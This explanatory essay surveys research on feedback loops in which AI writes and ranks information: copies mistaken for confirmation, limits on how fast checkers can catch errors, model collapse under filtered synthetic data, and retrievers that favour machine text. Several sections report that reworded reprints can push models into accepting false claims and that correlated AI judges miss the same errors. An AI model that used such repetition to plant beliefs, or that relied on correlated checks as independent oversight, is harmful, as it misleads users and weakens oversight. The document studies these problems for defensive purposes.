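# Whether external signals can correct loops in which AI both writes and selects information

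## What the loop is and when outside correction arrives in time

Artificial intelligence now both writes and selects information. Language models, programs that produce text by predicting likely continuations, write web pages, product descriptions, news summaries, computer code and scientific manuscripts. The same or other AI systems then choose among such texts by ranking search results, filtering submissions, summarising documents and grading one another's work. When the chosen texts become material for the next round of writing, they create a feedback loop, and a mistake that enters it can come back looking better supported than before. Whether something outside the loop can catch the mistake in time depends on the kind of check and on some fairly simple arithmetic.

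The share of machine-written text is already large enough to matter. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran about 490,000 English-language web pages through a program that estimates whether AI wrote or heavily edited a text. It flagged 10% of the pages collected in July 2026, and over a third of those published since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. It also flagged about 1% of .com pages in 2021, which gives a rough idea of its false alarms. The one-third figure covers only pages with a detectable date, and the Pew Research Center warns in its account of the method that these are not a random subset of the web. Dolezal and colleagues used a different archive and found a similar share, 35% of newly published websites.

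### A review and its copies

Kumari's *What happens when AI learns from info increasingly shaped by AI itself?* describes an everyday case. A technology website tests a gadget and publishes a review. An AI system summarises the review, a second website turns the summary into a buying guide, and a third rewrites the guide, perhaps with additions from a chatbot. A shopper then asks an AI assistant about the gadget. The assistant uses retrieval, meaning it fetches documents when asked a question and answers from them. It finds several websites that agree, but only the first one tested the gadget.

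Now suppose the reviewer measured seven hours of battery life and the summary gives ten by mistake. The guide and the rewrite repeat the wrong figure in good faith. The assistant retrieves one page with the right figure and three with the wrong one, and if it chooses the most common figure, it answers "ten hours". Somebody publishes that answer on a fifth page, also in good faith, and the next assistant finds four pages with the wrong figure and one with the right one.

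The summarising and rewriting tools here are generators, AI systems that produce content. The assistant is a curator, an AI system that ranks, filters, reviews or summarises content. Like many real products, it does both jobs, because it also writes an answer. A loop is any arrangement in which AI selects AI output and the selected output shapes what AI produces or selects next. Drift is a growing gap between what the loop treats as true or good and what actually is. An external signal is information about errors that does not come from the loop's own output, such as a second hands-on test of the battery or a run of complaints from buyers.

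Real systems do make errors of this kind. In February 2025 Google's AI Overview, the machine-written summary above its search results, cited an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. A. Shao (2025) uses this case to introduce the subject in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, but it was a single bad retrieval and does not prove that a loop exists. Kumari also notes that leading developers filter their data and use human feedback, so the gadget story does not describe every current system. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) says that the quality of the web can hold if people correct the false statements that models produce, but that both the web and the models may deteriorate if crawlers collect uncurated pages to train new models. Training closes the loop slowly, while retrieval can close it as soon as a search engine has indexed the new page.

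Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that some AI failures weaken the mechanisms that would have caught them. The same thing happens on a small scale in the battery example, since each copy of the error makes the one correct page look more like an outlier. This is another reason to treat the loop as more than a source of ordinary mistakes.

### Why repetition is not independent confirmation

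*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) compares two groups of three analysts who all predict that a firm will default. In the first group, one analyst has read the firm's audited accounts, another has seen payment data from its banks, and the third has interviewed its suppliers. The analysts in the second group give different and detailed arguments, but all three took their material from a single credit-rating report. The vote count is the same for both groups, so it doesn't show that the evidence behind them is very different.

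Bara defines redundancy formally. Let Θ be the fact in question, R the reports already in hand and Z a new report. The new report is redundant when I(Θ; Z | R) = 0, which means that someone who already knows R learns nothing more about Θ from Z. This doesn't depend on wording, so a redundant report can have a new author, argument and language, and two honest measurements may produce nearly the same sentence without being redundant. Bara proves that no method that looks only at the reports can, in general, tell copying from independent agreement, because either could have produced the same texts, and the two would warrant different conclusions. Telling them apart requires provenance, the record of where each report came from.

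He then tested the point with more than 20,000 calls to a language model that extracted estimates from synthetic documents. With one underlying document, he raised the number of reports from 1 to 32 and combined them as if they were independent. The combined estimate's stated range narrowed, but the estimate became no more accurate, so the range contained the true value in only 26.3% of cases, down from 94.0%. When he instead held the number of reports fixed and increased the number of separate documents to 16, the problem went away.

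AI curators often count copies as extra evidence, though this depends heavily on the model. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) made up claims about invented people, so that no model could know the answer beforehand, and showed them to four models as news reports. Llama 3.2, a small model, accepted 6% of the false claims after one report and 71% after three identical reprints under different outlet names. Phi4, a mid-sized model, went from 21% to 90%. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93% after a single report, leaving little room for repetition to raise the rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most capable of the four, went only from 64% to 76% with identical reprints, a rise that could be due to chance, but it accepted every false claim when the three reports used different wording.

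That last result is worrying for a web full of AI rewriting, because a generator produces this sort of variety. Metales and colleagues also measured how well standard text matching finds copies. It linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but none of the 600 articles reworded by three language models.

Two other experiments suggest the same. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave thirteen openly available models conflicting facts from fictional sources. The models generally favoured government agencies and newspapers over private persons and social media accounts, but repeating a social media claim once under the same account name was enough to reverse the preference. Telling the models to ignore simple repetition helped but mostly did not restore the original order. The setting was artificial, with tables of invented facts and a forced choice between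 two answers. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, used real web documents on 1,635 controversial questions. For one Gemini 2.5 model, paraphrases of a single opposing document overturned 75.6% of initial answers, compared with 63.7% for distinct opposing documents, although it took slightly more paraphrases than distinct documents to overturn an answer.

The strongest language models can discount copied reports properly when they are told the reports' provenance. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested newer systems on a problem with an exactly computable answer. Two sources issue three reports each, and the prompt states which reports share a source and how strongly they depend on it. At one level of dependence, three agreeing reports from one source carry as much evidence as 1.702 independent reports. Claude Opus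 5.5 weighted them at 1.700 and GPT-6.1 Sol at 1.702, while two smaller models from the same companies weighted them at 2.640 and 0.672. On the open web, usually nobody supplies the provenance, and Bara proved that a better reader cannot in general recover it from the texts.

Crude rules against repetition can also make AI less accurate. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did worse when they were told to count each source only once and reports from the same source had erred independently. In the test by Metales and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every false claim when told that all the reports were reprints of one wire story, but it also rejected every true claim about invented people. Medicine has a more careful convention, set out in the Cochrane Handbook, a standard guide to reviewing clinical evidence. Reviewers are told to link the publications from one trial and keep what is useful in each,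 while treating the trial as the unit of evidence. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that AI verifiers still give publications from the same trial too much credit.

### Five properties of an external signal

A signal can come from outside the loop and still be useless. Five properties decide how much it helps.

Independence is the degree to which the source of the signal does not share the loop's errors. A second reviewer who times the battery with a stopwatch until it runs down is far more independent than a second AI model that reads the same buying guides. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) offers a definition for software that also applies here. It counts an observation as external if it originates outside the inference that produced the candidate, so a critique does not qualify merely because a separate model call generated it. Different models also share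 many errors. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Kim and colleagues compared over 350 language models and found that when two of them were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

Coverage is the share of the loop's errors that the signal can detect. The stopwatch measures battery life, so it can't show whether the guide describes the warranty correctly. Even a highly independent signal can have low coverage, because a test finds only the errors it tests for.

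Delay is the time between an error's appearance and its correction. Buyers will eventually notice that the battery dies early, but by then the guide has had weeks to spread. Late feedback may also be impossible to connect to the error's cause. According to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), this can happen in AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, when a correction arrives after the agent has compressed or dropped the material in which the error arose.

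Capacity is the number of items that can be checked in a given time. An editor who can test five gadgets a week offers little protection to a site that publishes two hundred guides. Kasneci and Kasneci call it "fictional human oversight" when a person formally reviews AI output but lacks the time, evidence or authority to judge it. They propose measuring how many planted errors reviewers catch, which is a better guide to capacity than the number of reviews completed.

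The last property, effect, is whether anyone removes a detected error and its copies, and whether the error stays away. If the first site corrects its summary to seven hours but the guide and the rewrite keep the ten, the next assistant may well put the error back. *Retrieval as Reasoning* (2026) describes LLM-Wiki, a system in which AI compiles a reference work from source documents, with an "Error Book" meant to prevent this. The Error Book logs each recurring error with its cause, adds a rule against it for future pages and repairs the pages already affected. Its checks on content rely partly on AI verification against the sources, so a design with a strong effect may still have limited independence.

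### The race between errors and checkers

Delay and capacity interact, and a small model shows how. Let E be the number of errors in circulation. In each cycle, say a week, copying multiplies the stock by a growth factor g, the number by which it would grow if nobody corrected anything. Checkers then remove C errors. This gives

E(next) = gE − C

with zero as the floor. The stock shrinks when gE − C is less than E, which rearranges to

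E < C/(g − 1).

The outcome depends on which side of this limit the stock is on when checking begins. The limit is unstable because the distance between it and the stock multiplies by g every week. A stock slightly below the limit falls towards zero, and a stock slightly above it keeps growing.

If g = 2, C = 500 and there are 10 errors at the start, the limit is 500/(2 − 1) = 500. Without checking, the stock of errors doubles each week, from 10 to 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640. The table shows how the outcome depends on the week checking starts.

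| Checking begins in week | Errors at that point | One week later | Two weeks later | Three weeks later |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 160 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 320 | 140 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 640 | 780 | 1,060 | 1,620 |
| 7 | 1,280 | 2,060 | 3,620 | 6,740 |

The team can start as late as week 5 and still clear everything in two weeks, but if it starts a week later with the same skill, it never catches up.

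The exact deadline, when the uncorrected stock reaches the limit, is log[C/((g − 1)E₀)]/log g, where E₀ is the starting number. Here it is about 5.6 weeks. Because the stock grows exponentially, doubling the checkers to C = 1,000 adds only one week, for a deadline of about 6.6 weeks, and having ten times the original number would add a little over three.

Cutting the growth factor delays the deadline much more. With g = 1.5 instead of 2 and the original 500 removals a week, the deadline moves from about 5.6 to about 11.4 weeks. Most of the gain comes from slower growth, because errors don't reach 500 until about week 9.6. The rest comes from the limit, which rises to 1,000 because each remaining error now produces fewer new ones. Reaching 11.4 weeks at g = 2 through extra checking alone would take a capacity of roughly 26,000 removals a week.

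Showing the curator each chain of copies only once might lower g in practice. Metales and colleagues simulated a model that keeps learning from a stream of news, with an AI judge screening the stream. They showed the judge one report per detected chain instead of all reports. The share of copied lies that the judge accepted fell by 10 to 24 percentage points across four judges, while the share of truths accepted fell by at most 4.2 points on average. Accepting fewer lies should lead to fewer pages that repeat them, but the experiment did not measure growth over successive cycles, so it does not provide a value for g.

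Checking a fixed share of everything works differently. Suppose checkers examine a share c of all content each week, however much there is, and remove every error they meet. Then

E(next) = g(1 − c)E

and the stock shrinks whenever g(1 − c) is below 1. At g = 2 the share must exceed one half, and at g = 1.5 one third. The starting number has dropped out, so there is no deadline: a policy that works on 10 errors works on 10 million. The catch is cost, because the work grows with the volume of content. A staff of fixed size is in effect a shrinking share. In the example, 500 removals cover 78% of the errors present at the end of the week when checking begins in week 5, and only 39% when it begins in week 6, which is below the necessary half. Checks that keep pace with production therefore tend to be automatic ones, or ones that sit at a gate through which every item must pass.

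The model understates the checkers' work, because C counts the errors they remove and they have to find those errors first. If one item in a hundred is wrong and nothing marks it out, removing 500 errors means examining about 50,000 items. The model also overstates long-run growth, because no error doubles forever. Only a finite number of pages would ever repeat a gadget's battery life, for example. The equation describes the early phase, which is when the deadline falls.

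### What the arithmetic leaves out

The equation treats checkers as interchangeable and additive, which AI checkers are not when their errors correlate. By a standard result, which Shao and colleagues cite for normally distributed errors, k sources whose errors have correlation ρ are equivalent to k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.391 among nine AI judges, which makes them equivalent to about 2.18 independent judges. By the same formula, adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a different panel of ten judges provided as much evidence as 3.51 independent judges, even when all ten agreed.

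These figures describe only the weight of a vote. Ten models can still read ten times as many pages as one, but they will tend to miss the same errors. All nine judges in the first panel were wrong together on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items in the whole test would have been less than one.

Errors that no checker can recognise are worse, because adding checking capacity does not help. Suppose one of the ten original errors is of this kind. The checkers start in time and clear the other nine, but after ten weeks of doubling the remaining one has become 1,024, while the checking team's records list no remaining errors. Comparing checkers with each other does not expose the gap. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) proves that when agents search a collection for relevant items, little overlap between their finds means they must be missing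 a lot, but heavy overlap does not show that they are missing little, because items invisible to all of them do not affect the overlap. It also bounds how much one more agent of the same kind could add, but the bound does not apply to an agent of a new kind. A different type of signal may find errors that a larger team of the same type would never find.

The equation also assumes that corrected errors don't return. If half of them return from uncorrected copies, the effective capacity in the example drops from 500 to 250 and the deadline comes a week earlier, at about 4.6 weeks. Where the copies are and who reads them then matter as much as the total, which is why models such as *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (2026) trace distortion through a network of people.

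Copying can also help the checkers if corrections spread to the copies. In a sample of 200,000 news articles, Metales and colleagues found 37,705 that had a near-copy at another outlet. These formed 12,243 chains of about three articles each. A correction that reached every article in a chain would remove about three errors instead of one, which at g = 2 would give the checkers about a week and a half of extra time. But those articles date from 2017 to 2019, and the chains were found by text matching, which linked none of the copies that language models had reworded.

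## AI models trained on their own filtered output

Developers train models on text collected from the web. People publish what those models write, and the next collection includes some of that output. Developers also deliberately train models on model output, because this synthetic data costs far less than human writing. Over several generations, models trained on the output of earlier models can lose accuracy or variety, which researchers call model collapse. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* that the field has no agreed formal definition of the term, which causes some of the disagreement about how serious the problem is.

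### A bell curve copied from itself

The effect appears even without a language model. Suppose the battery lives of all gadgets on sale follow a bell curve with a mean of 8 hours and a standard deviation of 2 hours. A statistician tests 100 gadgets, calculates the mean and variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of their battery lives, and keeps only the bell curve with that mean and variance. She then draws 100 simulated battery lives from this curve, fits a new curve to them, and discards the old one. Each later generation repeats this step.

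Each new curve tends to be slightly narrower than the one before. This is because the statistician measures distances from the sample's own mean, and the sample's points as a group always lie closer to that than to the true mean. With 100 points, the expected variance is 99/100 of the previous one, so after 100 generations it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original. The mean also shifts randomly each time, and after 100 generations it has typically moved about 1.6 hours from where it began. The statistician cannot tell from the last 100 draws alone that the curve has narrowed or moved.

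The 37% is an average over many runs, raised by a few in which the variance happened to grow. A typical run ends at about 13%. The usual textbook correction, dividing by 99 instead of 100, stops the average from shrinking but doesn't prevent collapse. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses the corrected formula and shows that the variance still goes to zero in the long run. This happens because random gains and losses multiply, so a 50% loss followed by a 50% gain leaves only 75%.

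Rare cases disappear first. On the original curve, about one gadget in 44 lasts more than 12 hours. On a curve with the same centre but 37% of the variance, only about one in 2,000 does, so a sample of 100 will rarely include one.

Shumailov and colleagues (2024) named the phenomenon "model collapse" in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They distinguished early collapse, in which a model loses the rare cases, from late collapse, in which it confuses concepts and loses most of its variety. They trained each generation of a language model on the previous generation's output. By the ninth generation, a prompt about the architecture of church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. In 2023, the group had found that putting a small part of the original data back in each generation slowed the decline but did not stop it.

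In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) added each generation's output to a growing pile that still contained the original human data, and trained every new model on the whole pile. For linear models, they proved that the error then stays below a fixed limit, however many generations follow. The bell curve behaves similarly. According to a formula by Kazdan and colleagues, which Qiao and colleagues restate, the expected variance in the long run is 98.4% of the original with 100 samples per generation, whereas all of it is lost if the old data are discarded. The old data are an external signal fully independent of anything the models later wrote, but they contain nothing about gadgets released since.

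### What a filter adds

In these experiments, nobody rejected bad output. Developers usually do, with grammar checkers, tests, human raters or another AI model, and Yi and colleagues worked out what difference this makes. They studied linear regression, where the task is to find the weights that turn inputs x into an output y:

y = xᵀθ* + ξ

Here θ* is the list of true weights and ξ is random noise. A small set of real data gives a first estimate of θ*. The loop then generates new values of y from the current estimate, a verifier accepts or rejects each one, and the next estimate uses only the accepted values. The verifier has its own centre θc, and it accepts a value when

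|y − xᵀθc| ≤ r‖x‖ + σc

where r sets how tolerant it is and σc is its allowance for noise. The distance between θc and θ* is the verifier's bias. Its only output is yes or no, but enough of these answers gradually reveal θc.

Whether one round helps depends on a trade-off. For a single weight, let the error of the first estimate be 1/μ², where μ² grows with the amount of real data. After one round of filtering, leaving out some smaller terms, the error is

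m₂/n + m₂²/μ² + m₁²

where n is the number of accepted values, m₂ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much noise the filter leaves, and m₁ reflects the verifier's bias. With no bias, the round helps as soon as n exceeds m₂μ²/(1 − m₂²). If μ² = 100 and m₂ = 0.5, for example, 67 accepted values are enough, and a very large number would cut the error by three quarters.

A biased verifier adds m₁² to the model's error, and more synthetic data doesn't reduce it. Even with unlimited synthetic data, filtering helps only if m₁² is smaller than (1 − m₂²)/μ². This threshold falls as the amount of real data grows, so a verifier that improves a model trained on 100 real examples could damage one trained on 10,000.

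Over repeated rounds, the estimate converges to the verifier's centre, θc, wherever the truth is, provided that the number of accepted values keeps growing. Yi and colleagues prove that each round multiplies the expected squared distance between the estimate and θc by a factor below 1, apart from noise that fades as more values are accepted. If each round leaves 81% of the squared distance, only 1.5% remains after 20 rounds. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but does not change the final estimate. With a slightly biased verifier, the model may improve for several rounds and then get worse again. If an editor wrongly assumes that the gadget's battery lasts eight hours and filters accordingly, the loop will settle on eight hours even though the first reviewer measured seven.

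The experiments are consistent with this, although their verifiers were given a lot of help. In a simulation with eight weights, 100 real data points and 800 synthetic ones, one round reduced the error when the verifier's bias was small and increased it when the bias was large. Over 60 rounds with a biased verifier, the estimate moved to the verifier's centre, as predicted.

Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on only 500 handwritten digits. A second program, the verifier, was trained to tell real digits from generated ones. It kept the most realistic 10% of the output for each digit, and the generator retrained on those. After 40 rounds, the generator scored 21.17 on a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained directly on 60,000 real digits. Quality got much worse without the filter. The strongest verifier had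 itself trained on those 60,000 digits, so its selections gave the generator information missing from the original 500. With verifiers trained on less real data, quality plateaued early or even declined.

The third test used a small language model that wrote news summaries for 15 rounds. The filter kept the 12.5% of summaries that shared the most words with summaries written by people. The model's scores rose and then levelled off. Without the filter, scores fluctuated around the starting level. The filter relied on a human-written summary of every article, which is available in hardly any loop outside a laboratory.

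Filtering too strictly can increase a model's error even when the verifier is perfect. In *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, Sheen and Zhou (2026) assume a verifier that measures each answer's error exactly and rejects everything above a threshold. If retraining changes only some of the model's weights, as low-compute fine-tuning methods do, tightening the threshold first reduces the model's error and then increases it. One reason is that a strict threshold leaves few examples to learn from. Another is that when the model's own mistakes are large compared with the random variation in its answers, the accepted examples tend to be ones it already handled well, so they do little to correct its weaknesses. A moderate amount of randomness in the generated answers can reduce the error, because more of them then fall closer to the truth than the model's usual answer.

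### Filters that narrow the range

A verifier can also do damage if it has seen too little data, even if it is accurate about everything it has seen. Qiao and colleagues consider hospitals and banks that cannot pool their records for privacy reasons. Each has a small, unrepresentative set of real records and judges synthetic data by how closely it resembles that set. A hospital whose patients are mostly elderly would tend to reject realistic synthetic records of children.

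Their model again uses a bell curve and keeps all the old data, which prevented collapse before. But in each generation, only the samples closest to a preferred point are added to the dataset. The mean now moves to that point and the variance falls to zero, roughly as t^(−ψ) after t generations, where ψ is positive and depends on the filter. If ψ were 0.5, a tenth of the variance would be left after 100 generations. Keeping the original data doesn't prevent this, because its share of the dataset shrinks to about 1% after 100 additions of the same size, and all the added data is skewed toward the preferred point.

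The proof assumes normally distributed data and a filter that always favours one target, which makes the filter harsher than many real ones. Still, the proof identifies low coverage as a cause of harm by itself. As a partial remedy, Qiao and colleagues let several institutions build a common reference for the filter without exchanging raw records, which reduced the loss of diversity in their experiments.

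Human choice can work as a narrow filter too. Someone who asks an image generator for four pictures and posts the best one online is curating future training data. Ferbach and colleagues (2024) analysed loops in which models retrain on the outputs that people prefer. According to Yi and colleagues' summary, the model ends up producing only outputs with the highest preference score, and its diversity collapses.

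Suppose 1% of a model's product reviews are enthusiastic, and each round of selection by readers doubles the odds of an enthusiastic review. After seven rounds, the odds have risen from 1:99 to 128:99, so most reviews are enthusiastic. This happens without anyone making an error in the ordinary sense, because readers get what they choose each time. But the model is now trained to match what readers prefer instead of what reviews are like, which is worse for a reader who wants to know whether the battery is bad. Readers' choices are an external signal largely independent of the generator, but they catch almost none of the factual errors that readers find pleasant.

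### How much fresh data is enough

Unlike filtering, adding new real-world data doesn't require anyone to judge the model's output. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (Wang, Niu and Li, 2026) studies a dataset that grows each round with both new real data and output from the latest model. The next model trains on the whole dataset, and nobody knows which data are real. If the real data are representative, the model still converges to the true distribution.

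The speed depends on two numbers. One is α, the share of real data in each round's additions. The other is p, which describes how fast the same kind of model would improve on purely real data, with an error of about n^(−p) after n examples. After t rounds of mixed data the error is at most about

t^(−min(p, α))

apart from a logarithmic factor when the two are equal. With p = 0.5, any real share above one half costs nothing in the rate of convergence. Below that, progress slows sharply. Halving the error bound takes four times as many rounds when more than half of the additions are real, 16 times as many when a quarter are, and 1,024 times as many when a tenth are. These are upper bounds, so a model could do better, but they suggest that a small trickle of real data, while enough in theory, may be useless in practice.

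However, Wang and colleagues show that if the fresh data come from a fixed, biased source, the model converges to that source just as quickly. If the bias in later data fades fast enough, the process can recover from a bad start. Suppose people read AI-written buying guides and then repeat the wrong battery life in their own words. A perfect detector of AI text would pass their posts because humans wrote them, but the posts would still return the loop's error to the training data. Their value as fresh data depends on whether somebody learned the battery life outside the loop.

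### Where uncontaminated text comes from now

Humans wrote almost all text archived before ChatGPT's release. Developers need to know how much of the newer text is machine-written, but estimates differ widely.

The Pew Research Center's figures of 10% for all English-language pages and 35% for those dated after ChatGPT's release depend on one detector, an open model from Pangram, and only 10 to 15% of pages carry a date. Bestvater and colleagues compared the detector with Pangram's commercial model, and the two agreed in 96% of cases. But most pages contain no AI text, so two detectors can agree often just by labeling those pages human-written. Their agreement was 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers also set the open model's cut-off to match the commercial one, so this was hardly an independent check.

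In a newer and much higher estimate, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, put the AI-generated share in August 2026 at about 24% of all pages and 33% of English-only pages. They analysed 5.1 million pages in all languages from the same archive that Pew used, with the same open detector. For English pages, they added a second detector that works on a different principle. They corrected for both detectors' error rates, which they estimated using pages from before 2022 and texts of known origin.

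Missed AI text explains only a small part of the gap. On one benchmark, the open detector caught 72% of fully AI-written English texts. If it caught the same share in Pew's sample and wrongly flagged 1% of human-written pages, the corrected estimate would rise from 10% to about 13%. The two teams also used different cut-offs, and Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with less than 500 characters of text. The cut-off Visokay and colleagues used probably flags more pages of every kind, since it wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022 and 28.5% of bilingual ones. Until somebody runs both methods on the same pages, 10% to 33% is a reasonable range for English.

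Both estimates cover all online pages, old and new. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) estimated the 35% share for new websites in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*. They drew 33 monthly samples from the Internet Archive up to May 2025 and counted AI-assisted text as well. The firm Graphite, cited by Visokay and colleagues, found that the AI share of new English articles was roughly stable from early 2025 to early 2026. If two thirds of new text is still human, the real share is above the one-half mark in the example with p = 0.5. But this is only a rough comparison, because web pages are not a training set, and AI-assisted pages may contain new facts found by a person.

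Dolezal and colleagues also found that AI-written and AI-assisted sites resembled one another in meaning 33% more than other sites did, and that their average score for positive sentiment was about twice as high. They did not detect a rise in the rate of false claims as the share of AI text grew. However, they could have missed a modest effect, because they compared only 33 monthly averages and relied on 50 people to check claims that a language model had extracted. These results would fit early collapse, in which models lose variety before accuracy. They would fit equally well if models had always produced similar, positive text, without any loop.

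Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI text appears on about 6% of .gov and .edu pages and 30% of .com pages. They find it on 12% of pages at the most heavily linked sites and 28% at the least linked, which include those of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville. A developer could therefore reduce the AI text in its training data by using only universities, governments and well-known sites. But this is the kind of narrow filter that Qiao and colleagues warn about, and it would exclude small sites like the breeder's.

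Detectors might allow a more selective approach, though their quality varies widely. Pangram's newest commercial model flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from before 2022, so filtering with it would rarely discard human writing. In a benchmark of languages other than English, it caught 71% of AI texts, compared with 36% for Pangram's open model. All detectors have trouble with very short texts. Combining detectors helps less than their number suggests, because the two Pangram models often miss the same texts. Visokay and colleagues left the commercial model out of their main estimate for this reason.

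Marking text when it is generated would avoid having to guess later whether AI wrote it. A watermark makes a generator slightly favour certain words in a pattern that software can recognise. It can identify text only from generators that use it, and a rewrite by another model replaces many of the words that carry the pattern. *FORTIFAI* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that watermarks are not widely used. Dolezal and colleagues consider text watermarks easy to circumvent and doubt that laws that rely on them or on later detection will be adequate.

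The European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their systems' output in a machine-readable way, with an exception for systems that only assist with standard editing. Even if every provider complied, the marks would not cover pages already online, and a missing mark would not prove that a person wrote the text.

Dolezal and colleagues prefer to certify human work with signed provenance records, like those of C2PA, a technical standard for attaching a file's origin and editing history to the file. This suits training well because a developer needs enough reliable human text but doesn't need a complete list of machine text. But a signature shows who vouches for a file, and a person can sign something that a chatbot wrote. The record is also lost when someone copies the words into a new page.

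### Whether collapse is likely in practice

Many researchers doubt that large models will collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), as cited by Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues, criticize many experiments for using unrealistic conditions, such as training on synthetic data alone. Real developers filter their data and add to their old data instead of replacing it, and they continue to get new human text.

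The *FORTIFAI* experiments were meant to be more realistic. At each stage, a language model rewrote the entire previous training set and the researchers added a fixed amount of new human text, so the human share fell from 100% to about 15% over six stages. They did not reliably see collapse with fewer than six stages. The test was still severe, because most old pages on the real web survive unchanged. Changing the training rule to ignore words that the model already predicts with high confidence let the models tolerate over 2.3 times as much synthetic data before they collapsed. In the race between errors and checkers, this change lowers the growth factor. It adds no outside information, so it cannot identify which of the model's confident predictions are wrong.

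The same paper also cites contrary evidence from Dohmatob and colleagues, in which as little as 1% synthetic data caused collapse, and larger models or datasets did not reliably prevent it. The convergence result of Wang and colleagues, which this seems to contradict, applies to a process in which the synthetic data come from the latest model and improve as it does. Synthetic text that stays bad would do more harm, and the web has plenty of old output from weak models.

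Training is slower than retrieval, which gives developers months to filter a collection before a model learns from it. But once a model has learned an error, deleting the page it came from does not remove the error from the model. The error may persist until someone retrains the model or specifically corrects it, and in the meantime the model may write more pages that contain it.

On this evidence, a breakdown like the one with the jackrabbits is unlikely for a developer who keeps old archives and has a good supply of new human text. A gradual shift towards the filter's mistakes is more plausible, because the optimistic case relies on the filter as one of its defences. This shift would also be hard to notice. In the news-summary experiment, Yi and colleagues used the same word-overlap score to select the training data and to grade the result. If a developer does this with an AI judge, the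 grades will rise as the model picks up the judge's errors, and only a test from a different source could reveal them.

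## AI search engines that read machine-written pages

An AI search engine answers from pages that it finds when someone asks a question, so it can repeat an error that no model has trained on. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps. The system rewrites the question as search queries, and a search index returns candidate pages. A ranker scores the candidates and keeps the best few. A language model then receives the question and passages from those pages, and writes an answer with links to some of them.

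A false page affects the answer because its text becomes part of the model's input, but the model doesn't change. Correction could be as quick as indexing, because a page that leaves the index should drop out of the next answer, but in practice it is often slower.

Rankers work in different ways. Keyword rankers such as BM25, a standard formula, count how often the words of the query occur on a page and give rare words more weight. Dense retrievers use a neural network to turn the query into a list of numbers u and each passage into a list v, and score the passage by

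s = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + u₃v₃ + …

A passage can therefore score well without containing any of the query's words. The network usually learns from queries paired with passages that people have marked as relevant. MS MARCO is the most widely used collection of these pairs. A search engine can also use a language model to rank the candidate passages, which takes more computation.

### Why many rankers favour machine-written text

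In 2024, Dai and colleagues reported that dense retrievers rank machine-written text above human-written text with the same meaning, which they called source bias. They took two collections of human-written passages, had the language model Llama 2 rewrite each passage, and tested which version the retrievers ranked higher. Xion and Nejdl repeated the test in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026). On 300 queries about scientific claims, a retriever called ANCE put the right machine-written passage first for 24.7% of queries and the right human-written passage first for 15.3%. The two other retrievers they re-ran also favored machine-written passages.

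*Perplexity Trap* (2025) proposed a possible cause, which is that rankers might treat predictability as a sign of relevance. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, and machine-written text usually has a low score because models tend to choose likely words. Xion and Nejdl tested this explanation by measuring how predictable each passage was to the ranker's own network. On the scientific claims, a ranker called Contriever gave the higher score to the more predictable version in only 42.2% of pairs, below the 50% expected by chance.

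One proposed explanation for search models' preference for machine-written text is their training. Before the retrieval model Contriever was trained on relevance labels, it ranked the human version first for 27.7% of the scientific queries tested and the machine version first for 22.7%. After training on MS MARCO, it ranked the human version first for 24.0% and the machine version first for 31.0%.

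*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from tests of 13 rankers on 14 collections. The five rankers trained mainly on relevance labels all favoured machine-written text on every collection, although some of the differences could be due to chance. The other eight gave mixed results, and some strongly favoured human writing. Making the machine-written passages longer than the human ones did not reverse the preference of the first five.

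Training on MS MARCO usually shifts rankers towards machine text, but less consistently than both papers claim. When Huang and colleagues trained three rankers on it, the preference moved that way in 34 of 42 combinations of ranker and collection. In Xion and Nejdl's experiment, it did so in five of eight. Most of the exceptions were rankers that already favoured machine text strongly and came to favour it less. The training therefore seems to pull most rankers to a moderate preference for machine text, whatever their initial preference. Some of Xion and Nejdl's rankers also became much worse at finding the right passage, which makes Contriever the more informative case.

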